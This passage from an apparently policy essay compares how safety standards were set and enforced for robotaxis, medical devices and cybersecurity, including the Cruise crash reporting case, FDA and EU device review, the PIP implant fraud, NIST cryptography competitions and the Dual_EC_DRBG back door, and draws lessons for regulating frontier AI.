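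That afternoon Cruise sent NHTSA its one-day report, which left out the dragging. It gave the agency the full video the same day, but its ten-day report on 11 October also left out the dragging. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

California's DMV had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect, according to *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). In its suspension order, the DMV cited both the danger of the manoeuvre and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Fortune (2024) reported. Cruise's chief executive and several other leaders left.

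It is less clear whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Its law firm interviewed 88 people and concluded, in findings Cruise published, that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead officials. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The fact that Cruise handed over the full video supports that reading. But in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, on top of a $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA. A month later General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

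The fines were trivial for a company backed by General Motors, but losing its state permits stopped its driverless service within weeks. Only the state could impose that penalty, because only the state issued permits. NHTSA's requirement for a written account of what happened *after* the crash also mattered, because it made the company's omission a false report. A violation of a general duty to be open with the regulator would have been much easier to dispute.

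### Capture, speed, technical depth and legitimacy

The cases show that developers used their control of information in their own favour, or at least failed to share what officials needed. They give less direct evidence that companies captured regulators or standards committees. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Arizona's oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice, and that officials told crash investigators they had collected no safety information from companies. The committee believed that many other states' laws stifled innovation. This was deference to industry, but companies may not have needed to lobby for it. One voting member of the UL 4600 committee was a company that sells safety assessments. That created an opportunity for capture, but there is little sign that it happened, since the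 standard doesn't require anyone to buy such assessments.

Regulators acted quickly when they used powers they already had, but were slow to write a performance standard. California suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash. Uber's 2017 Volvo came with pedestrian emergency braking as standard equipment, yet the federal rule requiring such systems on new cars dates from 2024 and doesn't apply until September 2029. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed a further delay to 2031, saying the technology had progressed less than expected (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The rule demands more than the Volvo could do, including avoiding pedestrians at up to 45 mph, but a 2031 start would still come 14 years after the basic feature was already on sale.

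Developers had the deepest technical knowledge of their systems, but Uber's case shows that such knowledge doesn't guarantee sound safety engineering. Regulators wrote a precise test for a narrow task in Regulation 157, but the test they wrote in California was poor. The state made companies report how often their systems disengaged, which critics said could encourage a developer to let a struggling system keep driving. A UL 4600 safety case would probably expose gaps like Uber's, because the method requires someone to look for them. But because companies can keep their safety cases private, it is much harder to establish whether the standard has reduced crashes.

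The developers' standards did worst on legitimacy. No one outside Uber, including the woman in Tempe, had a say in its decision to remove the second operator. UL 4600 gave a consumer group a vote, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the state's 2026 rules followed extensive public comment. Waymo has earned some trust by publishing data that outsiders can check. But among these rules, Britain's Act is the clearest example of a legislature itself deciding how much risk road users should bear.

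## What does the record of medical devices show?

Manufacturers, standards committees and regulators share the work of setting rules for medical devices, whereas in the car industry they mostly wrote their rules separately. American and European device manufacturers follow many of the same consensus standards, and the main difference is who checks the result. In the United States, a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), does this, while in the European Union it is usually done by a private company that the manufacturer chooses and pays. Comparing the two systems therefore gives some evidence about how much the choice of checker matters.

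### One device on two routes

Suppose a company writes software that examines emergency department head scans and moves those with suspected brain bleeds to the front of the radiologist's queue. Two consensus standards would shape the company's work in either market.

ISO 14971, the risk management standard, requires the company to identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduce the risks that are too high, and keep monitoring once the product is on sale. The main danger here is a missed bleed, because that patient waits while the radiologist reads the flagged scans. In an invented example, a hospital scans 10,000 people a year, 300 of them have a bleed and the software misses 5% of those, so 15 patients a year could wait longer than they would have without it. The company might respond by setting a maximum wait for every scan. But ISO 14971 sets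 no limit on how many delayed patients are acceptable. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it leaves the company to set its own criteria.

IEC 62304 covers how companies write and maintain medical software. It sorts software into three classes by whether a failure could cause no injury, minor injury, or serious injury or death. A late diagnosis of a brain bleed can kill, so software that detects bleeds would probably fall into the strictest class, and the company would have to document a detailed design and test each unit of code. This standard doesn't set a minimum accuracy for finding bleeds either.

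In the United States, the FDA decides whether a company can sell medical device software. Under its *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018), the agency judges whether a consensus standard is suitable and, if so, recognises all or part of it in a public notice. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Two New Guidance Documents on Voluntary Consensus Standards* explains that a company can declare that it meets a recognised standard instead of submitting complete data and test reports. The consultancy Johner Institute lists ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 among the recognised standards, but warns that meeting them may not be enough for approval.

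In 2007 the FDA noted that its own staff had helped to develop many of the standards that committees send it. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, the agency has also complained about careless use of standards, such as companies citing an edition that it doesn't recognise.

The software would probably take the American 510(k) route. The company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate (a device already on the market), often with laboratory tests alone. The highest-risk devices, such as pacemakers, normally need premarket approval, which requires a clinical trial and reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Nearly all AI-enabled devices have come through 510(k), many with little or no clinical evaluation, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

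*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (2023) points out that equivalence shows only that a device is about as good as its predicate. If the predicate found 92% of bleeds, a reviewer might accept a product that finds 90%, and the maker of a later product that finds 88% could then cite that one as its predicate. Anthropic's fixed 2023 baseline for its weapons threshold is meant to prevent this kind of drift.

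In the EU, the company would hire a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has designated to check devices. The notified body would audit the company's quality system, review the technical file and issue the certificate the company needs before it can sell the device. FDA's *Recognition of Standards and Withdrawal* notes that the same consensus standards are an optional way to meet European requirements, and they bring a presumption of conformity if the Commission has harmonised them. European law sets general safety and performance requirements, so a notified body has to judge whether the software is safe enough, while an FDA reviewer mainly judges whether it matches an older product. The European test is better in principle, but the notified body has a commercial reason to keep the company as a client.

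### Did 510(k) let through more dangerous devices?

*Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman and colleagues, 2011) examined the 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious health problems or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had come through 510(k), the easier route, and 21 (19%) through premarket approval. Thirteen of the 80 belonged to the highest-risk class, which was supposed to need premarket approval, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012). The FDA had cleared 228 devices of that class through 510(k) between 2003 and 2007. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended phasing out 510(k).

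The 71% figure is misleading because the FDA clears far more devices through 510(k) than through premarket approval. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, took every device that came to market by either route between 2008 and 2017 and followed it to the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 10.7% | 27.1% |
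| Recalled for the most serious hazards | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

After allowing for time on the market, the rate of first recall was 2.7 times as high for devices with premarket approval, and the rate for the most serious recalls was 7.3 times as high. A pacemaker is riskier than a powered wheelchair to begin with, and the FDA more often requires follow-up studies of high-risk devices, which can reveal faults. The higher rates therefore don't mean that clinical trials make devices dangerous. Measuring how much harm stricter review prevents would require comparing similar devices that took different routes, which neither study did.

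Two studies published in January 2023 come closer to identifying a flaw in the 510(k) route itself. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had the most serious kind of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44%) relied on a predicate that had also had such a recall. Devices based on recalled predicates had 6.4 times the risk of a later serious recall compared with matched controls.

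*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) used software to trace the predicates (earlier devices cited as equivalents) of 35,176 devices. Of the devices studied, 11.4% had a serious or moderate recall. Fewer than 1% cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls, but these devices had a 9.3-percentage-point higher chance of recall.

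Some types of device may fail more often than others, so these results don't prove that the bad predicate caused the later fault. Still, it is hard to see why a company should be able to cite a recalled product without showing that it has fixed the problem. Joseph Ross, a Yale professor, told Medical Xpress (2023) that the FDA can't close this loophole without an act of Congress.

Full premarket review has limits too. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes a study by Mooghali and colleagues of 193 high-risk devices approved between 2014 and 2023. They found that most features of a device, its main trial and its review did not predict whether it was later recalled, and concluded that regulators need strong monitoring after approval.

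### Europe was faster, with more recalls

Under the EU's older and looser rules, many new devices reached European patients first. In a 2016 BMJ paper, Thomas Hwang and colleagues studied new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices. Of those approved in both the EU and the United States, 63% reached Europe first. Safety alerts or recalls later affected 27% of devices approved first in Europe, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (2025) reports the same pattern. Companies may have taken their riskier designs to Europe first, which would explain part of the gap.

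Kramer and colleagues also discuss a comparison of the two systems, but the device industry funded it, which is a reason to treat it with caution. Independent researchers had trouble producing a better one because the European approval process was so secretive. When one group asked manufacturers for the clinical data behind their devices, only 2% shared it.

### The breast implants that passed inspection

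Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold silicone breast implants with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. PIP had told TÜV that it used medical-grade gel, but it filled many of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

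TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP could hide its industrial silicone before a visit, but it would have found its records harder to explain if an inspector had compared the amount of approved gel it bought with the number of implants it sold.

TÜV maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported. Legally, this was a fairly strong defence. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the old directive gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced inspections, but did require them to act on evidence that a device might not comply, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations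 of Notified Bodies* (2019). The court left questions of liability to national courts, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) explained.

French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV was liable. In 2013 one court held it liable, and CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* says the court thought a suitably thorough inspection would have uncovered the fraud. An appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, but France's highest civil court reopened the matter in 2018. In May 2021, 11 years after the implants had come off the market, the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the company's liability to some claimants. It dismissed many other claims, including those of every woman who had received her implants before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland.

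TÜV could have missed the industrial silicone without being corrupt, because its client, PIP, controlled what it saw. A notified body that insisted on surprise visits when the law didn't require them might also have lost business to a less strict rival. The FDA had less reason to accommodate the company. It inspected PIP's factory in 2000, when PIP wanted to sell saline implants in the United States, and sent a warning letter about its manufacturing. But saline implants were a different product, so the inspection doesn't prove that a public inspector would have found the industrial silicone.

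### Stricter checks and longer queues

*EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) notes that the scandal heavily influenced the EU's new device law. The Medical Device Regulation was adopted in 2017 and has applied to manufacturers since May 2021. It requires notified bodies to make unannounced audits at least once every five years and to test product samples. It also requires more clinical evidence, and notified bodies had to qualify again before they could issue certificates under it.

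Too few notified bodies had qualified to certify devices under the new EU rules. There were only 18 in 2020 and 42 by 2023, according to *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the notified bodies' association. BioWorld's *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (2022) reported that, by late 2022, more than 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire within about two years, and pending applications outnumbered completed ones by more than four to one. The EU extended the transition several times because of the shortage, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*.

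The queue was still long in 2026. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) surveyed every notified body and found that by the end of February they had received 32,898 applications and issued 18,010 certificates. For certificates covering both the product and the quality system, about half of the bodies typically took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract, and another 31% took 19 to 24 months. Manufacturers were partly responsible, since only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete.

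The notified bodies had refused 989 applications, about 3% of the total. The most common reasons were that the device was outside the body's remit or the application was incomplete. Notified bodies can keep demanding changes until a device passes or its maker gives up, so an outsider can't use the low refusal rate to tell a strict body from a lenient one.

The new law also reduced the choice of devices. More than half of the EU's device companies have cut their product range, according to an EY study for the Commission cited in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) found that patients had gained from stronger safety requirements and oversight, but that the costs were disproportionate, especially for small companies and makers of niche devices. It noted that limited data made costs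 and benefits hard to quantify, so nobody knows whether the stricter checks prevented more harm than the loss of devices caused.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the rules (Amand-Eeckhout, *Medical devices*, 2026). The proposal would end fixed five-year renewals of certificates and make notified bodies' timetables more predictable (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, 2026). TÜV-Verband, the association of German TÜV inspection companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* (2026) that the proposal would also largely abolish unannounced audits. Inspection companies earn money from audits, so their opposition is unsurprising, but unannounced audits were the most direct remedy for what PIP did. The European Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*,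 2026).

### Do industry fees capture the FDA?

American manufacturers pay for their reviews too. Congress first let the FDA charge them in 2002. In fiscal year 2025, the standard fee was about $24,000 for a 510(k) application and about $540,000 for premarket approval. Every five years the agency negotiates the fees and its target review times with the industry, and Congress must then renew the arrangement.

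Critics worry that an agency funded by manufacturers' fees will treat manufacturers as its customers. A 2011 press report, reproduced in the National Center for Health Research's *Device Review Process Faulted*, said the FDA had put off some of its toughest proposals for reforming 510(k) under pressure from device makers. This is evidence of influence, but companies could have applied the same pressure through Congress even if they had paid no fees.

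The case for fees is that an agency without money can't review much. KFF Health News' *Study: Expedited Medical Device Reviews Account For Majority Of Recalls* cites a 2011 NPR report that the FDA lacked the staff and budget for premarket reviews of most new devices. Dubin and colleagues point out that fees also help pay for factory inspections and other surveillance. They cite an earlier study that found no significant increase in recalls associated with the fee laws between 2007 and 2016. That finding is weak evidence for either side, because recalls could rise if the FDA became careless or if it became better at finding faults.

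A manufacturer pays the FDA whatever the agency decides and can't take its application to a competing agency, so the fees give it much less leverage than a client has over a notified body. The fees are more likely to skew the agency's priorities, because they come with negotiated targets for review times, and delays are much easier to count than the injuries that a longer review would have prevented.

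### Approving changes in advance

AI software can change many times a year, and a significant change to a device normally needs a new application. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the FDA's predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer update AI software after clearance without a new application for each change the plan covers. Under the current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device.

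A plan for the brain-bleed software might allow the company to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. The company could release a new version under the plan only if it found at least 92% of the bleeds in a fixed set of scans kept out of training, and raised false alarms on no more than 8% of healthy patients. If the company wanted the software to detect skull fractures as well, it would have to apply to the FDA again.

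The company can therefore update its product as often as it likes, but it can't lower the pass mark by itself, which a developer can do under California's SB 53. The method works best when software has a narrow purpose and its errors are easy to count.

### The two systems on the four tests

Manufacturers have more opportunity to capture their reviewers in Europe, because they choose who reviews their devices. PIP is the clearest example of the danger, though it exploited weak inspection rules and there is no good evidence that TÜV knowingly helped it. The evidence of industry influence at the FDA concerns general policy more than decisions on individual devices.

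The FDA, a public agency, now reviews devices faster than Europe's private notified bodies. It aims to decide nearly all 510(k) applications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer, while most notified bodies need more than a year. The FDA is faster partly because 510(k) requires less evidence. Europe was faster for many devices until it made its checks stricter, so its earlier speed came partly from weak checks.

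The shared standards gave engineers a sound method for finding and reducing risks, but a device's safety still depends on the pass mark the manufacturer proposes and on whether the reviewer can recognise a bad one. FDA staff have relevant expertise because they help write the standards and review devices. Outsiders have much less information. Only 17.5% of a random sample of 1,000 devices cleared through 510(k) had any published research, according to the *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*.

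The American system has the better claim to legitimacy, because Congress set the legal tests and a public agency applies them. But it is still far from open. The same review describes research on surgical meshes that found the scientific evidence for their equivalence was not public, although the law required it to be. European patients had no part in the contract between PIP and TÜV, and many had to go to court to find out what TÜV owed them.

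## What does the record of cybersecurity show?

A cybersecurity standard has to withstand people who deliberately search for its weak points. Its mistakes are therefore more likely to come to light than those in a medical software standard, because patients and scanners can make software fail only by accident. People in cybersecurity have also tried several ways of writing standards. Card companies imposed one on shops by contract, and the US government drafted another with industry and left it voluntary. Cryptographers compete in public to design encryption standards, and regulators have made security rules binding for the power grid and pipelines.

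### Card companies' rules for shops

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets out how businesses must protect the card data they handle. Visa released the first version in December 2004, and two years later the major card companies formed a council to maintain it. Its 12 main requirements include encrypting card numbers sent over public networks, limiting which staff can see them and regularly testing systems for weaknesses. The card companies require the banks that process payments to make merchants comply. A merchant that breaks the rules can be fined or lose the ability to take cards.

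Card companies wrote PCI DSS, a private standard, mostly for other businesses to follow, whereas an AI company writes its safety framework for itself. Card companies suffer when thieves steal card numbers, but merchants pay much of the cost of preventing the thefts. The card companies therefore have good reason to make the rules strict and less reason to ask whether each one is worth the expense.

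Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* tracks how many organisations met every requirement at an interim check, some months before their annual assessment. Nearly all of these organisations had passed an assessment before.

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2019 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations meeting every requirement | 48.4% | 55.4% | 27.9% | 43.4% | 14.3% |
| Average share of controls not in place | 6.8% | 5.8% | 7.7% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

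The figure of 14.3% exaggerates the neglect, because a business with one lapse among hundreds of controls counts as a failure. The average organisation had a smaller share of controls missing in 2023 than in 2015. The samples also seem to be small. The fall from 32.4% in 2022 to 14.3% in 2023 could mean that 11 of 34 organisations passed in the first year and nine of 63 in the second. Verizon also suggests that moving to a new version of the standard distracted companies in 2023.

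Even so, many companies passed their assessment and then let their protections lapse, an attitude Verizon calls "fire and forget". PCI DSS doesn't explicitly require companies to measure how robust their controls are, and much depends on how hard an assessor is willing to probe. Companies most often let regular security testing slip. Only 47.6% fully met that requirement in 2023, compared with 90.5% for encrypting card data in transit.

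The evidence from breaches is more favourable to the standard. Information Security Buzz reported that, in Verizon's 2017 study, none of the organisations whose card breaches the company had investigated was fully compliant at the time. Judging by the interim checks for 2015 and 2016, roughly half of the victims should have been compliant if compliance made no difference. A year later, eWeek reported that only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed card breach had met the requirement to track and monitor access.

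However, investigators search a hacked company much more thoroughly than an assessor does before a breach, and they know which failure they are looking for. Companies that follow PCI DSS carefully probably take other precautions too. Verizon also sells advice on compliance, which gives it a reason to emphasise the benefits. The breach figures are good evidence that compliant companies are safer, but they don't show how much of that safety comes from the standard. In the PCI Security Standards Council interview *Payment Security Insights with EUCM Speaker Chris Novak*, a Verizon expert conceded that companies with better compliance do not necessarily have more effective controls.

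### A voluntary framework that nobody measured

In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to develop a cybersecurity framework for critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking. NIST drafted it with industry in public workshops and published it a year later. The framework is voluntary (Insurance Journal, *Most Critical Infrastructure Sectors Haven’t Adopted NIST Cybersecurity Framework*, 2022).

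The NIST Cybersecurity Framework originally grouped security work under five headings: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A 2024 revision added governance. An organisation using the framework describes its current practices, chooses a target and plans how to reach it. A water company could choose an easy target, reach it and truthfully say it uses the framework. This flexibility helped NIST finish in a year, because companies with very different systems didn't have to agree on a minimum.

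The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has tried to find out whether the framework works. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* found that most of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors had taken steps to encourage its use. According to MeriTalk's *Critical Infrastructure Agencies Must Fully Adopt NIST Cyber Framework, GAO Says*, all 12 organisations that GAO selected were using at least part of the framework and reported varying improvements, such as better identification of risks. But self-reports from 12 users can't show what would have happened without the framework. GAO concluded that the extent of any better protection would be "largely unknown" until agencies reported on whole sectors.

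GAO advised the responsible agencies to measure adoption and improvements, but later found that most had not. By 2022 agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three of the 16 sectors, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO report calls for critical infrastructure agencies to assess adoption of cybersecurity*. Eight years after publication, the government could not tell whether one of its best-known security standards had made critical infrastructure safer. Verizon's figures for PCI DSS have many faults, but they exist because merchants must undergo assessments.

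### Competitions to break a standard

Cryptographic standards specify the mathematics that keeps data secret or proves who sent a message. NIST learned the value of open competition partly through a bad experience with a closed process. When it sought an encryption standard in the 1970s, it had no cryptographers and relied on the NSA, an intelligence agency, to judge the submissions. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, explain that the NSA pressed for a 56-bit key instead of the 64-bit key IBM wanted, which cut the number of possible keys by a factor of 256. In 1998 campaigners and engineers built a machine for $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

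By then NIST had begun a competition for a replacement. It published draft criteria for comment, invited designs from around the world and encouraged researchers to publish attacks on them. Entrants gained if a rival's design failed, and academics could build a reputation by breaking one. Of the 15 full submissions, only one came solely from US authors. Deutsche Telekom's entry dropped out almost as soon as the company presented it. NIST published reports on each stage and in 2001 adopted a design by two Belgian researchers as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The NSA later approved AES for classified information.

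NIST still invites such attacks. It says in its *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* that these attacks have helped it choose between candidates and correct mistakes in designs that became standards.

#### HAWK fails before anyone relies on it

HAWK was a digital signature scheme designed to stay secure against quantum computers. On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, it became one of nine designs to reach the third round of a NIST competition, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). HAWK disguised a simple lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. To break it, an attacker had to recognise the original grid.

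In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed that an attacker who found a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid could instead solve a puzzle with at most half as many dimensions, but they didn't know how to find such a symmetry efficiently. An Anthropic researcher who was not an expert in lattices then had the company's Mythos model work on the problem. Mythos found a usable symmetry in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

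For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The designers had published that version only as a practice target. The two larger versions remained far too hard to break, though the estimates fell from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², according to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), whose company sells security assessments. But HAWK's main attraction was its small size, and restoring the intended security margin would have required keys about twice as large.

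Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours later. No product had to change, because nobody had deployed HAWK.

AI deserves some of the credit, but human reviewers were already close to a successful attack. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had nearly succeeded, and a person reached similar results later the same week, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Another researcher had used GPT-5.6 to draft a weaker attack using a different mathematical approach 11 days before Anthropic's publication. Someone would therefore probably have broken HAWK soon anyway, although NIST's evaluators had let it through two months earlier.

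The case also suggests that attacks found with AI are becoming harder to check. HAWK's attackers could demonstrate their attack by recovering a key from the practice version. Mythos also found a faster attack on a weakened form of AES in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to verify it. Participants in NIST's discussion of HAWK asked for AI-assisted attacks to come with working demonstrations or proofs that a computer can check. Without them, reviewers may have to choose between ignoring valid attacks and spending months on false ones.

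#### Dual_EC_DRBG stays in use for years

Dual_EC_DRBG was a method of generating the random numbers that encryption keys depend on. It used two points on a mathematical curve, and anyone who knew the secret relationship between them could predict the output. If the points are properly chosen, that relationship is practically impossible to work out. The NSA supplied the method, and Kostyuk and Landau say there was strong reason to believe the agency knew the relationship.

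The NSA took the method to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and ISO before bringing it to NIST. Kostyuk and Landau call this a clever move. ANSI's membership fees kept most universities out, and ISO admitted only national bodies, so academic cryptographers, the people most likely to spot a flaw, had little part in the early scrutiny. NIST then relied on work from these consensus bodies, and many of the proposals it opened for review were not fully public.

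Researchers warned NIST about the method before and after it published the standard. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that the method's output was not properly random. The comment period had closed, but NIST was still editing the text. NIST also asked the NSA about a possible back door, and the NSA replied that users could choose their own points. When a NIST researcher asked where the standard points came from, he was told that the NSA had said not to discuss it. NIST looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the method and found none, but it did not ask whether corruption was possible. It published the standard later that year. In 2007 two researchers publicly explained how a back door could work, but NIST left the method in place.

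That changed only in September 2013, when newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about the agency's efforts to weaken encryption. Within days, NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. It removed the algorithm from its standards the following April, partly because of a "lack of public confidence", as Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) reported. About 70 government vendors were still using it when the story broke.

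Hackers linked to the Chinese government may also have exploited the weakness, which was apparently designed for American spying. Kostyuk and Landau cite a Bloomberg report that in 2012 the hackers altered the points in network equipment made by Juniper, an American company.

NIST had only four cryptographers when it approved the method, and by 2019 it had more than tripled their number. It also began to accept submissions only in writing and promised to name the NSA whenever the agency helped design a standard. But the comparison with AES suggests that understaffing was only part of the problem. NIST had also doubted its own expertise when it began the AES competition, and it compensated by giving outsiders the full designs, time to attack them and good reasons to try.

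### Binding rules for the grid and pipelines

A blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two years later, Congress made reliability standards for the grid mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which grew out of the industry's voluntary council, drafts the standards with industry experts and puts each one to a vote of utilities and other interested parties. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then approves the standard or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to address a subject but can't write the standard itself. Utilities that violate a standard can be fined more than $1 million a day.

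In January 2008 the regulator, FERC, approved NERC's first compulsory cybersecurity standards, which the industry had drafted. But it told NERC to remove wording that let utilities rely on "reasonable business judgment" or accept a risk instead of meeting a requirement.

FERC left a gap in the 2008 standards, which let each utility decide which of its assets were critical and therefore needed protection. In April 2009 NERC's security chief reported that only 29% of companies owning or running power plants had identified even one critical asset. NERC eventually replaced this discretion with fixed criteria, such as a plant's generating capacity, which took effect in July 2016. NERC worked much faster under a deadline. In March 2014, after gunmen had damaged a Californian substation the previous year, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard on physical attacks, and NERC delivered one in May.

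The US government had only voluntary security guidelines for pipelines until criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline in May 2021. The hackers entered its office network through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. Colonial shut down the main fuel pipeline to the East Coast for several days as a precaution.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipeline security, issued its first order on 27 May 2021, less than three weeks after the attack. It required operators to report cyber incidents within 12 hours and name a security coordinator. A second order, on 20 July 2021, required specific technical measures on fixed schedules. The TSA did not publish the full text or invite public comment. Operators objected that some of the measures suited office computers but could disrupt the older equipment that controls pumps and valves.

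On 21 July 2022 the TSA rewrote the second order to specify outcomes. Operators had to restrict access, monitor for intruders, fix known weaknesses according to risk, and separate office networks from control systems so that fuel could keep flowing if one was compromised. Each operator proposed its own measures, but the TSA had to approve the plan and could then enforce it.

The prescriptive order gave operators urgent instructions when the government knew little about their defences. Once both sides had a year's experience, the looser rule made more sense. Schuett and colleagues recommend that AI regulators move in the opposite direction, from principles to rules. The pipeline case is compatible with their advice, but it suggests that regulators should expect to revise early rules, whichever kind they start with. Like a device maker with an FDA-reviewed change plan, a pipeline operator has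 some flexibility but can't exempt itself from requirements, because the TSA must approve changes to its plan.

### Which approach did best?

The TSA was by far the fastest because it used emergency powers and skipped consultation. NIST took a year to write its voluntary framework. Competitions take longer, which makes them a poor way to deal with an emergency. NIST took four years to choose AES, and its main competition for quantum-resistant cryptography has taken even longer. NIST called for proposals in 2016 and chose HQC, one of the winners, in March 2025, with a final standard due about two years later, according to NIST's *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection*.

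The power grid has the clearest example of a regulator catching an industry's attempt to weaken a standard, but Dual_EC_DRBG shows that public authorities can need oversight too. A competition protects better against capture by either industry or government, because people independent of the drafters can publish attacks. NIST kept Dual_EC_DRBG even after critics published their findings, so a competition still needs an honest organiser.

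NIST's competitions also have a strong claim to legitimacy. Researchers from many countries can enter, attack the designs and comment on the criteria, which helps explain why governments that distrust the United States still use AES. Merchants have much less influence over PCI DSS, and cardholders have almost none. Congress gave the TSA its powers, but the TSA made pipeline operators follow an order that the public couldn't read. FERC has a better balance, since it answers to Congress and takes public comments before approving a standard.

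The competitions have the greatest technical depth, mainly because of the attacks. HAWK's designers were experts, but they still overlooked a symmetry. An attacker who finds such a flaw can demonstrate it, and then credentials no longer matter. No single experiment would settle whether a list of good security practices is adequate, so a committee can debate that for years.

Surviving attack is still only evidence that nobody has succeeded yet. SIKE, another candidate for quantum-resistant encryption, withstood several years of public review before researchers broke it in about an hour on a laptop.

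## Do these records hold for AI, given its speed and scarce expertise?

The open competitions that have served cryptography well depend on researchers publishing their attacks. A researcher who breaks a signature scheme can post the method online, but one who gets a model to explain how to make a virus more contagious can't responsibly publish the answer. Frontier AI differs from cars, medical devices and security software in several ways like this, and the differences don't all favour the same standard-setter.

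### Where the comparisons strain

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose three writers include two former senior AI officials from the NSA and NIST, points out that examiners of American stockbrokers have never produced a finding that was itself a national security asset. A body that tests frontier models would soon produce such findings, which would make it a target for foreign spies. This favours government laboratories, which can handle secret results, over consensus committees with members from dozens of countries. But testers can still publish how often a model's safeguards failed without revealing the method that got past them.

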